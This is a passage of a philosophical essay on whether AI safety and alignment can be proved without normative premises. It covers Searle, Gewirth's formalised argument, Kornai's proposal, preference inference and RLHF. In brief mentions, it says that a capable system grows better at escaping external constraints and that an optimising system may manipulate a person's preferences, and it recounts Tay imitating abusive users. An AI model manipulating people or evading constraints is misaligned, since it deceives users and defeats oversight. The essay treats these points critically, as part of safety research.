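3. Jones has placed himself under an obligation to pay.
4. Jones is under an obligation to pay.
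5. Jones ought to pay.

Searle grants that the steps need extra premises but argues that none of them is moral. Getting to line 2 takes two premises. The first is a fact about English, that saying these words in the right conditions is promising. The second is that the conditions hold, meaning that Jones is serious, speaks English, and isn't drugged or acting in a play. Line 3 follows because promising, by definition, is placing oneself under an obligation. The last two steps are tautologies, provided other things are equal. The conclusion doesn't depend on anything Jones wants.

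James and Judith Thomson objected to the proviso "other things are equal". It seems to mean that Jones has no weightier duty, such as using the money to save a destitute relative, and that is a moral claim. Searle's answer was to move the proviso into the conclusion, which becomes "other things being equal, Jones ought to pay". Pigden thinks this answers the Thomsons' objection, because a conditional duty is still a substantive duty.

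R. M. Hare's deeper objection, which Pigden develops, concerns whether promises oblige people by definition. Searle says they do, and that asking whether one ought to keep promises is as empty as asking whether triangles have three sides. He thinks people miss this because they confuse it with the question of whether society ought to have the institution of promising. But William Godwin, a radical philosopher of the 1790s, denied that promises oblige anyone. He argued that if what I promised is just, I ought to do it anyway, and if it is unjust, I ought not to do it whatever I said. Godwin's view is eccentric, but he plainly knew what a promise was, which suggests that the obligation is not part of the word's meaning.

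Pigden's parallel case is a duel. In 1829 the Earl of Winchilsea publicly accused the Duke of Wellington of plotting against English liberties, and Wellington challenged him. By the code of duelling, Winchilsea ought to have apologised or fought. An argument just like Searle's derives this "ought" from the words of the challenge. Yet many people at the time understood the code and thought duelling barbaric. The argument establishes only what Winchilsea ought to have done *according to the code*, which is a descriptive statement, like the earlier one about what the ward's rules forbid. Likewise, Jones ought to pay according to the rules of promising. Concluding that he morally ought to pay requires the bridge premise that people morally ought to do what those rules require.

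Searle replied that obligations require consent, which Jones gave and Winchilsea didn't. Pigden calls this a convenient invention, since people throughout history have believed they had duties to parents and princes that they never agreed to. Searle also considered an anthropologist who goes through the five lines and reports only what the natives *call* promising and obligation. He accepted that the lines can be read this way but insisted that, read literally, they are still a valid argument.

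They are, but the literal reading raises a problem. If "promise" in line 2 means an act that actually binds people, then the supposed fact about English, that saying certain words is promising, already includes the claim that saying them binds people, which Godwin would reject. If "promise" means only a move in a social practice, Godwin can accept line 2 and reject line 3. So accepting the institution is normative, at least in the sense the argument needs, and the norm enters at line 2 or line 3 depending on what "promise" means.

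Hume defines virtue as whatever wins a spectator's approval. This definition would supply the missing premise, since keeping promises pleases spectators who understand what promises are for. Pigden objects, in a version of Moore's open question argument, that a well-informed spectator could conceivably approve of something that isn't a virtue.

### What every agent must accept

Godwin could step outside the institution of promising. Nobody who does anything can step outside acting, and this is where the American philosopher Alan Gewirth began in *Reason and Morality* (1978). The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alan Gewirth (1912-2004)* sets out an argument that each agent is supposed to go through in the first person:

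1. I act for a purpose that I have chosen.
2. I therefore regard the purpose as good, in the sense of worth achieving by my own standards. A burglar regards burglary as good in this sense.
3. I can't succeed in my purposes, whatever they are, without freedom and well-being. Freedom is control over my behaviour by my own unforced choice. Well-being runs from life, health and food to education and self-esteem.
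4. I must therefore regard my freedom and well-being as necessary goods.
5. I must therefore hold that other people ought not to interfere with them, which is to claim a right to them.
6. My ground for the claim is only that I am an agent with purposes, so I must grant the same right to every agent.

Gewirth called the resulting rule the Principle of Generic Consistency. It requires agents to respect the freedom and well-being of the people their actions affect, as well as their own.

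According to the encyclopedia, Gewirth's argument shows at most that every rational agent must *hold* that all agents have rights. Gewirth doesn't claim that facts about agents entail those rights. He thought it was enough that rational agents must accept them, because what I ought to do can only be what I am rationally justified in thinking I ought to do. That is itself a disputable claim about "ought". Still, if every sufficiently rational machine really had to accept the principle, that might be enough for someone worried about AI, whether or not the principle is true.

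Step 5 is the hardest to accept. The encyclopedia defends it by saying that an agent who claimed no right would be treating the loss of its freedom as acceptable, which it can't do. But "unacceptable to me" can mean that I will resist losing my freedom or that others would be wrong to take it, and only the first follows from my needing it. A chess player needs her opponent to leave her king alone if she is to win, but she doesn't think her opponent ought to do so.

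Most critics have focused on step 6, according to *Gewirthian Prudence, Generic Agency, and Moral Rights* (2024), which defends Gewirth. In *Can Utilitarianism Justify Any Moral Rights?*, Gewirth describes the rights claimed up to this point as prudential, because the agent bases them on its own needs. They become moral through universalizability, the principle that if a reason justifies a claim for me, it justifies the same claim for anyone else it applies to. An egoist can apply this principle and still avoid morality. She grants that your needs give *you* a reason to demand that she leave you alone, just as hers give her a reason to demand it of you, but it doesn't follow that your needs give *her* a reason to comply.

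A very capable AI might claim the rights for itself alone on the ground that it is more intelligent. Gewirth can answer that it would need freedom and well-being even if it were less intelligent, so being an agent is ground enough. But that answer works only if needing something gives an agent a right to it, which brings the dispute back to step 5.

### Nine premises in Isabelle

People have argued about Gewirth's book for decades, partly because it is 380 pages long. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller translated its argument into the proof assistant Isabelle in *Formalisation and Evaluation of Alan Gewirth's Proof* (2018), and added a stronger version in 2019. The theorem of the 2019 version is that, from every agent's standpoint, every agent has a right to freedom and well-being. A standard laptop checks the proof in under a second.

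Standard deontic logic can't express the argument. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller (2019), in *Harnessing Higher-Order (Meta-)Logic to Represent and Reason with Complex Ethical Theories*, combine several logics inside higher-order logic, which can quantify over purposes and properties as well as people. They take a logic of conditional obligation from José Carmo and Andrew Jones. It has a two-place operator for "it ought to be that p, given q" and distinguishes what is possible in principle from what is actually open. They represent the first person with David Kaplan's logic of words such as "I", in which a sentence can be true in every context where someone could say it, yet not be necessary. For example, "I am here now" is true whenever anybody says it, but the speaker could have been elsewhere. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller call such sentences *a priori* and use them to model what an agent must accept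 simply because it is an agent.

Apart from the rules of this logic, the proof has nine premises, all in the Isabelle file *Theory GewirthArgument*. It also defines someone as having a right to something if it ought to be that nobody interferes with their having it.

| Premise, in words | Whose premise |
|---|---|
| Anyone who is an agent is essentially an agent. | The formalisers' |
| If someone acts on a purpose, it is good for them. | Gewirth's |
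| If a purpose is good for someone, so is whatever they need for it. | Gewirth's |
| **If something is possible, it ought to be so, given that it is a priori good for someone.** | The formalisers' |
| Everyone needs freedom and well-being for every purpose. | Gewirth's |
| It is possible for anyone to have freedom and well-being. | The formalisers' |
| It is possible for anyone to lack them. | The formalisers' |
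| If something ought to be so, it ought to be open to happen. | The formalisers', after a passage in Gewirth |
| Someone interferes with a thing exactly when it is not open to happen. | The formalisers' |

Some of these are odd. The last one implies that if an illness makes someone's well-being impossible, somebody is interfering with it. But the premise in bold is what introduces the norm. Its formalisers describe it as "seeking the good" and call the resulting obligation instrumental, which suggests an obligation that binds only the agent whose good is in question. However, the operator takes no agent as an argument, so "It ought to be that I am free" is no more about my duties than about yours. This premise therefore already contains the disputed move from what I need to what other people owe me. The rest of the proof only has to go from "I ought to have freedom and well-being" to "this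 ought to be open to me" to "nobody ought to interfere". Extending the right to all agents is then easy, because nothing in the proof depends on who "I" is.

The premise in bold is also much stronger than it looks. In Carmo and Jones's logic, "it ought to be that p, given q" can be true only if p and q are true together in some world. Here q is "p is a priori good for someone", which the formalisation treats as true in all worlds or in none. So the premise implies that *everything* possible is a priori good for everyone. By the rules that the Isabelle proof uses, anything that could be either true or false then ought to be true, and also ought to be false. The premises therefore give everyone a right to freedom and well-being, and also a right to be without them. Isabelle's model finder reports no inconsistency because this logic allows conflicting obligations. The right can be derived without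 the assumption that I act on a purpose, which is Gewirth's starting point.

A plain conditional would avoid this result: if something that could go either way is a priori good for someone, it ought to be the case. The argument still goes through with this replacement, and it then does need the assumption that I act. But the conditional is explicitly a bridge premise, linking what is good for one agent to what ought to be the case, so anyone who rejected step 5 will reject it too. The formalisation is useful here because critics and defenders can now argue about one line.

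### An AI that reasons its way to safety

In *Bounding the impact of AGI*, Kornai (2014) proposed Gewirth's principle as a restraint on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with at least human autonomy and reasoning. No machine can square the circle with ruler and compass, whatever its intelligence or goals. Kornai hoped that Gewirth's principle would bind future machines in the same way if it were a theorem about all agents. He called for a formal proof, which Fuenmayor and Benzmüller later supplied.

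Kornai, Bukatin and Zombori (2023), in *Safety without alignment*, develop the proposal as an alternative to aligning AI with human values. They argue that people disagree about values, and that a system gets better at escaping external constraints as it improves. It also gets better at reasoning, so they conclude that a system whose ethics rested on its rationality would become safer as it became more capable. Much of the paper is a research plan to confine AI systems to a sandbox, where they can act only by running theorem provers, and to set them tasks that progress from understanding formulas to moral reasoning.

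The comparison with squaring the circle fails because that theorem limits what anyone can do, whereas Gewirth's would limit only what an agent can consistently believe. An AI that violated people's rights would at worst be contradicting itself. Kornai acknowledges this difficulty, noting that agents live with contradictions all the time and citing Robert Nozick's remark that philosophers can offer only rational reasons for being rational. Engineers might build a system that always acts on the moral conclusions it proves, but its safety would then depend on their having built it correctly, which is the problem the proposal was meant to avoid.

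Kornai also notes that an AI would have to recognise humans as agents before it owed them anything, and that people themselves poison termites with few qualms. A loose coalition of AI systems might deny that it has a single "I" from which the argument could start. Kornai quotes two philosophers who reject Gewirth's project. E. J. Bond complained that it turns wickedness into intellectual incompetence, and Kornai agrees but says that is the whole point. Kai Nielsen thought the argument had to be wrong somewhere and that the task was to find where; the premise in bold is a good candidate.

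In their detailed proposals, Kornai and colleagues resort to definition. Their dictionary defines pain as a bad sensation caused by injury, and they treat "bad" as an instruction to minimise whatever it describes. For a machine, they suggest, injury might be a voltage outside certain bounds or an error in memory. Engineers would choose the bounds. For disputes such as abortion, they expect only proofs relative to some ranking of moral principles, which they compare to mathematical proofs relative to axioms. This is sensible, but the ranking is then a normative axiom.

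### If the facts fix the values

Suppose that the natural facts fix the moral ones, as supervenience holds, and that the patient in our example ought to get her dose. Then she ought to get it in every possible world with exactly the same natural facts. Since premises entail a conclusion if it is true in every possible case where they are true, the natural facts might seem to entail the "ought".

But as Pigden points out, the link between agony and duty isn't a truth of *logic*, even if it is a necessary truth. Similarly, there may be no possible world in which a glass contains water but no hydrogen, yet "the glass contains water, so it contains hydrogen" isn't logically valid, because logic doesn't fix the meanings of "water" and "hydrogen". The models that logicians use to test validity include some that are chemically impossible. A proof needs a premise to exclude them, and a proof that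 moves from agony to duty likewise needs a premise linking the two.

Supervenience alone wouldn't provide that premise. Suppose that on one moral theory the ideal worlds are those where patients in pain get relief whatever the cost, and on another they are those where the hospital stays within its budget. Both theories satisfy supervenience, because on each the moral facts depend entirely on the natural facts, yet they can differ on whether to give the dose. An engineer who added supervenience as an axiom could prove that if one robot behaves well, an exact duplicate in exactly similar surroundings does too, but would need another premise to prove whether the first robot behaves well.

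### Axioms that may be true

Moral realists, who hold that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them, can accept everything so far. On their view, a premise such as "needless agony is bad" may be true, and people may know that it is, even though nobody can derive it from the facts, which is normal for an axiom. *The is-ought problem* points out that rules of inference lead from one statement to another but never supply the first, in arithmetic as much as in ethics.

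*The Specification Trap* (2025) criticises researchers who assume a moral framework and then use data to fill in the details, saying that this moves the is-ought gap without crossing it. A realist can agree and see no harm in moving the gap, provided that the framework is true and there is good reason to believe it. The paper also argues that one common assumption, that human values take the form of a utility function, is false. This objection is more serious and, right or wrong, is the kind a realist should want, because it is about whether the assumption is true.

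Philosophers give different accounts of how anyone could know a moral axiom. Some realists think a few are evident to anybody who understands them. Others recommend testing general principles against judgements about particular cases and revising whichever seems less secure, much as scientists adjust theories and observations to each other. Naturalists expect ordinary evidence to play a larger part, as it did in the discovery that water is H2O.

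*The is-ought problem* doubts that such methods will bring people to agree, and offers an evolutionary explanation. Brains that reasoned badly about the physical world left fewer descendants, so people came to share a way of reasoning about facts. Moral reasoning evolved to handle social life, which keeps changing, and no single system prevailed. Realists can reply that disagreement doesn't show there is nothing to know, and that people once disagreed about duelling and mostly no longer do. The evolutionary explanation is harder to answer, because if natural selection favoured moral beliefs for their usefulness and not for their truth, even universal agreement would be weak evidence that they are true. A common response is that our ancestors didn't need to understand infinite sets to survive either, and we still trust mathematics. But mathematicians can check their beliefs against proofs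 and applications, and it is unclear what ethical beliefs could be checked against.

Some normative axioms are less uncertain than others. "Needless agony is bad" is about as secure as any claim in ethics, and a realist may reasonably say that we know it. But the hospital's robot also needs an axiom about how much money a patient's relief is worth, and even people who are sure that needless agony is bad will disagree about the amount.

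## Can "aligned" be defined as doing what people want?

The hospital could leave somebody else to decide how much relief is worth, by building a robot that does whatever a certain person, H, wants. H might be the patient, the doctor in charge of the ward or the hospital's director. Many researchers describe their aim in roughly this way. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) quotes one group asking how to create agents that behave in accordance with the user's intentions.

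Defining "aligned" as doing what people want is probably the best reply to the thesis that a safety theorem needs a normative axiom. What a person H wants is a fact about H, so "the robot does what H wants" is a descriptive statement, and it can be true even if H wants to poison someone. If "aligned" means only this, alignment can be proved from the robot's code, a world model and a description of H's wants, without an "ought" at any step.

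### What the definition achieves

The reply is logically correct. Facts can entail other facts, and no barrier theorem rules this out. The definition is also much closer to the ordinary meaning of "aligned" than "never runs out of battery" was to that of "Good". A theorem of this kind would be valuable, because one of the main fears about advanced AI is that a system will pursue an aim nobody wanted. People with different moral views could also work on the same proof, just as two locksmiths can agree that a key fits a door while disagreeing about who should have it.

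Gabriel is less confident that the technical work can be separated from the choice of values. The technique may favour some values over others, whereas on what Gabriel calls the "simple thesis", researchers can solve the technical problem first and load in whatever values they like later. In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward, which suits moral theories on which people should also maximise something, such as happiness. It is less obvious how to make such a system respect rights, which forbid certain acts however much good they would do.

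As with "Good", the norm comes in when somebody acts on the theorem:

1. The robot does what H wants. (Descriptive: proved)
2. The hospital ought to deploy a robot that does what H wants. (**Normative: assumed**)
3. The hospital ought to deploy this robot.

If H is a doctor who steals opioids from the ward, line 1 may be true, but line 2 is a terrible premise. An engineer can fairly answer that the theorem was only about line 1. This is an advantage of the definition, because it leaves the moral premise outside the proof, where people can argue about it. But "aligned", like "safe", sounds like praise, which makes line 2 easy to miss.

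Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2018), in *Mimetic vs Anchored Value Alignment in Artificial Intelligence*, consider a more general bridge premise, "machines ought to have our values". They accept that it yields normative conclusions when combined with facts, but they think it is a bad premise because most people cheat a little, and machines that copied them would do harm. They also call it self-defeating, because people don't want to have all the values they observe in others. This second objection works better against copying people than against doing what they want, because a machine that did what people want would also have to take into account that they don't want to be cheated.

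Even an honest H may not be enough. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) points out that a system can serve its operator perfectly and still harm everyone else. Its example is a recommendation engine that keeps users on a platform, as the platform's owner intends, by making them scroll compulsively.

### Which wants?

A patient in pain may ask at three in the morning for a dose that she would refuse at noon, and it is unclear which choice reflects what she wants. Gabriel distinguishes six things that a system might align with and finds difficulties with all of them.

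| Target | The robot does … | A difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | what she tells it to do | King Midas got exactly what he asked for. |
| Expressed intentions | what she intends it to do | She may be misinformed, or intend harm. |
| Revealed preferences | what her behaviour shows she prefers | People choose things that hurt them, and people with little hope learn to want less. |
| Informed preferences | what she would want if she were rational and informed | A rational, informed person can still want to hurt others. |
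| Interests | what is best for her, objectively speaking | Stealing may be in her interest. |
| Values | what it morally ought to do, as she or her society defines this | Somebody has to choose whose definition counts. |

Statements about her instructions and intentions are descriptive, while statements about what is best for her are normative. The last target describes what people believe, because it includes the qualifier "as she or her society defines this", even though it looks normative. Gabriel accepts that in practice a system could be aligned only with beliefs about value.

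Informed preferences are harder to classify as descriptive or normative. "What she would choose after reading the leaflet and sleeping for eight hours" is descriptive, though difficult to find out. "What she would choose if she were fully rational" isn't clearly descriptive until somebody defines "rational". Edelman and colleagues make this point about economists who try to correct people's preferences, for instance by ignoring choices made under addiction. Preferences alone can't determine what counts as full information or which conditions disqualify a choice. An engineer can stipulate an answer, and the theorem will then be purely descriptive. But the engineer makes a normative decision if they pick eight hours' sleep over a year of reflection because they think the resulting choice deserves more respect. The same applies to proposals that AI should do what humanity would want after long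 reflection.

People's wants also change, and a capable system might change them. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) warn that a system that optimises for someone's current preferences may end up manipulating that person. A robot could make "H gets what H wants" true by persuading the patient to want less medicine. To forbid this, the specification has to separate acceptable ways of changing someone's mind from unacceptable ones. Teaching her about side effects is presumably acceptable and frightening her isn't, but that distinction is partly moral.

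### Whose wants?

Suppose the patient wants the dose and the director wants to save the money. A robot that serves both needs a rule for combining their wants, and a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi seems to supply one. As Zhi-Xuan and colleagues explain, it assumes that each person has a utility function, a numerical score for outcomes, and prefers whatever has the highest expected score. It assumes the same of the AI system. It also assumes that the people share the same beliefs, and that if everyone prefers x to y, so does the system. The system's utility function must then be a weighted sum of theirs:

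*U(x) = w₁U₁(x) + w₂U₂(x) + … + wₙUₙ(x)*

Suppose the dose is worth 1 to the patient and 0 to the director, and withholding it is worth 0 to her and 1 to him. The robot gives the dose if her weight is larger than his and withholds it if his is larger. The theorem doesn't determine the weights. Harsanyi gave a moral argument for making them equal, which is that someone who didn't know which person she would turn out to be should treat every possibility as equally likely. Even equal weights don't determine the robot's choice until somebody fixes the units of each person's utility, because multiplying all the patient's utilities by ten leaves her preferences unchanged but gives her ten times the influence.

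Voting avoids the problem of units. Kim and colleagues discuss the Moral Machine, a website that has collected over 30 million answers about whom a driverless car should save. One research team used these answers to choose between options by Borda count, which gives an option more points the higher each voter ranks it. The result shows which option is right only if we assume that the option with the most points is right. Kim and colleagues doubt that assumption and point out that Pennsylvania's constitutional convention of 1838 voted 77 to 45 to deny Black men the vote.

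There is also more than one way to combine individual preferences into a collective ranking. Gabriel cites the impossibility theorems of Kenneth Arrow and his successors, which show that every such method violates some condition that looks very mild, so choosing a method means choosing which condition to give up. Gabriel would rather look for principles that people with different moral views could each accept for their own reasons, possibly including human rights. It is sensible to aim for a fair way of choosing principles rather than proof of the true moral theory, but "fair" is itself a normative word.

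### One button, eight explanations

All this assumes that somebody already knows what H wants. Inverse reinforcement learning is a family of methods for finding out, in which a program observes a person's behaviour and infers a reward function, which scores each action in each situation by how much the person wants it.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that behaviour alone can't reveal a person's reward function. They model a person as a reward function R, which represents what she wants, and a *planner* p, which turns what she wants into what she does and so includes all her skill, habits and biases. Together they produce a *policy* π, which specifies what she would do in every situation. In symbols, p(R) = π.

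*For every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π.*

The one-line proof is to let p be the planner that produces the policy π from every reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann assume the observer already knows the whole policy, so watching for longer can't help.

Suppose a patient can either press a button beside her bed that releases a dose, or wait. For simplicity, assume she wants to do one or the other, and ignore how strongly. A planner assigns one of these two actions to each of the two possible wants, so there are exactly four planners.

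| Planner | If she wants to press | If she wants to wait |
|---|---|---|
| Rational | Presses | Waits |
| Perverse | Waits | Presses |
| Always presses | Presses | Presses |
| Always waits | Waits | Waits |

Two possible wants and four possible planners make eight explanations. Four remain after she presses the button, since she may want to press and be either rational or someone who always presses, or want to wait and be either perverse or someone who always presses. An observer who first considered all eight equally likely should still think the chance that she wants to press is one half. The perverse planner is far-fetched, but wanting to wait and always pressing is a fair description of addiction.

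A wrong guess about the reward function can lead to very bad results. Armstrong and Mindermann adapt an earlier theorem to show that, whatever the robot does, there is some reward function on which it falls short of the best possible result by at least half the largest possible shortfall. Without assumptions about the planner, the person's behaviour can't rule out that reward function.

*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that even perfectly rational people's choices leave some ambiguity about what they want. Paying a commuter a pound for each stop nearer home, and charging a pound for each stop farther away, adds the same total to every route that ends at home, so the rewards change without changing the best route. Armstrong and Mindermann note that observers can resolve much of this ambiguity by watching rational people in enough different environments.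 Watching irrational people in more environments needn't help, because the observer may be wrong about the planner in all of them.

### Preferring the simplest explanation

Scientists also face many theories that fit the same data, and they usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann tested whether this would help, measuring the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. They found three absurd explanations that are about as simple as any:

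- She wants nothing at all, and her planner simply outputs her policy.
- She wants to do exactly what her policy prescribes at each moment, and always does what she most wants.
- She wants *not* to do what her policy prescribes, and always does what she least wants.

Any program that describes a planner and a reward function can also compute the policy, by applying the planner to the reward function. A few more lines of code turn the policy into any of these three explanations. So each of the three is at most slightly longer than the simplest explanation.

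Every sensible explanation of a person's behavior has a mirror image that predicts the same behavior. The mirror image reverses all the rewards and has the planner reverse them again before it acts, which makes the program only barely longer. For example, a mother who wants her children to thrive, and mostly succeeds, behaves exactly like one who wants them to suffer and is hopeless at making that happen.

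These results assume a programming language in which such manipulations are short, as they are in ordinary languages. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible explanation is considerably more complex than the absurd ones, because it would have to include the details of human bias, such as why an irrelevant number seems to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. This is plausible but unproved. Their argument against relying on simplicity doesn't depend on it, because a robot can't use a rule that doesn't distinguish a reward function from its opposite.

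Such ties are harmless in physics because two theories that make identical predictions are equally good for making them, as one of the two researchers observes in the forum post *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*. But a robot trying to help the patient has to do more than predict her behavior, and the two explanations of her button press call for opposite actions.

Armstrong and Mindermann call their result an instance of the is-ought problem, which seems only partly right. What the patient wants is a fact, so the failure to infer it from her behaviour is a gap between two kinds of fact, like a doctor's inability to distinguish two diseases by their symptoms. The proof resembles Russell's in holding one thing fixed while varying another, but Woods and Maguire's octopus example showed that many subjects allow proofs of that form. Words such as "irrational" and "bias" do introduce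 a norm, because calling the button press a mistake means measuring it against some standard of how she should have chosen. The "normative assumptions" that Armstrong and Mindermann ask for include both factual guesses about what people are likely to want and normative views about what counts as roughly rational.

### Adding assumptions

People infer each other's wants all the time, and often agree about what someone wants. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must therefore share assumptions that go beyond the evidence and a preference for simple explanations. If so, engineers could try to write those assumptions down.

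One way to find out what a person wants is to look at how they reached a decision. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker with Bob. She has a strong hand, Bob is acting as if his is stronger, and she calls. She may want his money and think her cards are probably better. Or she may want to flatter him by letting him win, and think his confidence shows he will. Either aim would explain the call, though the two are opposites. If Alice were a computer program, an engineer could check whether it estimates her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner. But the engineer would have to rely on the program's variable names being accurate, and a brain has no such names.

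The usual assumption is that people are noisily rational, meaning they tend to choose what they want but sometimes slip. In the standard version, Boltzmann rationality, the probability of a choice is proportional to e^(βU), where U is its expected utility and β measures how reliably the person chooses well. For the button, this makes the probability of pressing 1/(1 + e^(−βd)), where d is how much more she values pressing than waiting. If she presses three times out of four, βd is about 1.1, so pressing is worth 1.1 units more to her than waiting if β is 1, and 1.1 units less if β is −1. Her choices alone can't show whether β is positive, so the conclusion that she prefers pressing depends on assuming that it is.

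Most people would grant that assumption, but noise is a poor description of addiction or habit, which push people in the same direction every time. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose to treat such behaviour as *resource-rational*, meaning that people make sensible use of limited time and brainpower, for instance by relying on habits to save the effort of planning. They think this may avoid Armstrong and Mindermann's problem, and it does make the perverse planner look unlikely, since finding the worst action generally takes as much thought as finding the best. It is less clear whether the proposal would distinguish a patient who wants the drug from one who wishes she could stop.

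Other researchers choose assumptions to suit the case. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes a game in which the player serving gets a reward of 1 for winning and 0 otherwise, which makes it easier to infer what the player believes. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) drop the assumption that people already choose well. They consider people who are still learning and either approach Boltzmann rationality over time or have "no regret", meaning their average shortfall against the best fixed choice shrinks towards zero. They prove that some methods of inferring these people's preferences have guarantees, and that in other cases no guarantee is possible.

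These are good replies to Armstrong and Mindermann, who also say their result is no reason for despair. The assumptions are largely hypotheses about psychology, and evidence from outside the observed choices might support them. A theorem that relies on them has the form "if people choose in this way, the system will learn what they want". Such a theorem is useful and mostly descriptive, and it does not affect line 2 of the deployment argument.

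### Asking instead of watching

Engineers can also ask people, and the wording of the question matters. Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023), in *Judging facts, judging norms*, wrote four simple codes: a dress code, a policy for school meals, a rule about dogs in an apartment building and guidelines for online comments. Each code banned three features, such as high sugar content in a meal. For each code, they collected 2,000 images or texts and had 20 people judge every item in each of two ways.

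One group never saw the code and said only whether each of the three features was present. If a person marked any feature as present, that counted as a violation. The other group read the code, said whether the item violated it, and then picked the features that justified their answer. Logically, the two methods should give the same result.

People using the first method found more violations of all four codes. On average, the share of people finding a violation differed by less than 8 percentage points for clothing and comments, and by 15 to 20 for meals and dogs. The two groups differed significantly on 3.5 per cent of the comments and 37.8 per cent of the meals, and on 63 per cent of the meals that people found hard to classify. Telling the first group about the setting, for example that the clothes were for an office or school, did not remove the difference.

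Balagopalan and colleagues then trained models on each set of answers and tested how well each model predicted the second group's judgements. Models trained on the factual answers were harsher and less accurate. The drop in accuracy was about as large as that from corrupting 20 to 40 per cent of the training labels. The researchers suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when a wrong answer could harm someone, whereas a wrong answer about sugar only misdescribes something. The codes were invented and all the participants came from one online marketplace, so the size of the effect may differ elsewhere.

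Both sets of answers are descriptive, like any survey results, so the experiment doesn't demonstrate the is-ought gap. The practical lesson is that engineers who want a system to judge as people do should collect people's judgements, not reconstruct them from facts and a rule. Everyone in the second group saw the bridge premise, "a meal with high sugar content breaks the policy", but they still didn't apply it as the researchers did with their if-then logic.

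### Learning values by copying people

Kim and colleagues call alignment *mimetic* when a system learns to judge and behave as people do, and *anchored* when its behaviour is tied to things that are valuable in themselves, such as honesty or health. A mimetic machine is as honest as the average person, while an anchored one is honest apart from familiar exceptions such as lying to a would-be murderer.

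They begin their case against copying people with an example of bad reasoning: few people tell the truth, so not telling the truth is ethical. They think mimetic alignment makes the same mistake of inferring what is ethical from what people do. Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned from Twitter users, who sent it racist and misogynistic messages. It began replying in kind, and Microsoft shut it down. Copying people would also reproduce their biases, such as judging an action less ethical because it happened to turn out badly.

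Yet copying works well in one of their own examples, a robotic wheelchair that learned to keep to the right by watching pedestrians. On a crowded New York pavement, they say, it might have become a "demon wheelchair", but its designers had chosen a place where people behaved considerately. So someone who builds a mimetic system needn't argue that whatever people do is right. She can assume the bridge premise that the system ought to behave as *these* people do *here*. That premise was reasonable for the wheelchair, though Tay's designers relied on a much worse one.

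Kim and colleagues offer a principle of generalisation as an anchor. In their example, someone steals a watch from an open display because she wants it and can get away with it. If everyone with those reasons stole, the shop would install security and she could not get away with it. She can't rationally believe that her reasons are consistent with everyone acting on them, so the theft is unethical. They say the principle comes from logical analysis alone, but a thief can accept the analysis and still ask why it makes stealing wrong, as the egoist did with Gewirth. The anchor is therefore another normative axiom, though an explicit one.

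Popular opinion still matters in their scheme, as a fact to which the principle applies. In some countries, drivers push into moving traffic without waiting for a gap, which is safe because everyone expects it. A machine should factor in what local drivers consider acceptable when it evaluates whether such a manoeuvre is ethical.

### Is every fixed specification doomed?

*The Specification Trap* argues that no fixed statement of values can keep a system reliably aligned as it becomes more capable and autonomous. One method it criticizes is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their choices, and developers train the original model to give answers that the second scores highly. A record that someone chose answer A looks the same whether the choice came from conviction, a whim, conformity, a misunderstanding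 or an attempt to influence the AI.

The paper also criticises Constitutional AI, in which developers write principles in ordinary language and have the model use them to critique and revise its own answers. The principles are normative, but the paper argues that training teaches the model only which revisions count as compliant, not what the principles mean.

Both objections raise questions of fact, not the is-ought gap. Whether someone chose from conviction or on a whim is a fact about that person, so human feedback has the same problem as the button. The objection to written principles concerns what the model has learned. Student nurses also learn from examples and corrections, and some grasp the point while others learn to satisfy the examiner. Researchers would have to study the model to find out which kind of student it resembles.

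The paper's conclusion also doesn't follow from the gap alone. Suppose that needless agony is bad, and that developers write this into a specification they never revise. The specification needn't fail just because they didn't derive this from data. The paper favours an "open" specification, which a system would keep revising through its dealings with people, but concedes that this doesn't solve the is-ought problem either. If the gap were enough to make a fixed specification fail, it would make an open one fail too.

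The paper also relies on Isaiah Berlin's view that values such as liberty, equality and mercy have no common measure, so no single ranking of them is correct. A fixed specification could leave some options unranked, but the paper argues that the system must still choose one of them when it acts.

The other claim is that AI systems change the world their specifications were written for. For example, developers might define consent as explicit approval, which works well until users come to trust an assistant as a companion and approve things they would have refused from a stranger. This is the paper's best argument against *fixed* specifications, and it doesn't depend on Hume being right. The paper claims to show that the known remedies for its three problems undermine one another, but not to rule out every fixed approach.

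### Why preferences deserve any weight

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object to treating preferences as the foundation of alignment at all. Expected utility theory describes how to satisfy preferences and requires them to be consistent, but it gives no way to judge which ones are worth satisfying. It doesn't determine how to value human and animal lives, or when a democracy may give up equality for efficiency. People also don't start their reasoning from preferences. A patient who refuses a drug usually has a reason, perhaps that she wants to be awake when her daughter visits, and a robot that has this information can respond sensibly if the visit is cancelled.

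Developers don't really train on preferences, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues add, because the people who compare a chatbot's answers mostly judge which is more helpful, truthful or harmless, not which they would personally like to receive. The researchers therefore suggest aligning each system with norms that suit its role and that the people affected should agree on. A general-purpose assistant would aim to be a good assistant, one that helps people with their own projects, leaves hard choices to them, doesn't manipulate them and refuses to hurt others. This specification explicitly includes the word "good", so somebody has to spell out what it means.

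A defender of preferences may find this paternalistic. Committees that decide what a good assistant does can be wrong about what is good for a particular patient, and she usually knows more about her own life than they do. Those are strong reasons to let her decide. But the committees' mistakes are a reason only if we care what is good for her. And if she should have the last word even when she is mistaken, that is because it is her body and her pain, which is a moral reason.

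## How has ethics been written in deontic logic for machines?

Someone who thinks the patient should have the final say about her own pain can write that as a rule for the robot. Machine ethics is the field that tries to build machines that follow moral principles. Deontic logic was an obvious language for writing those principles because it already has symbols for obligation and permission. The resulting systems work in different ways, but people supply the norms in all of them.

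### A proof before every act

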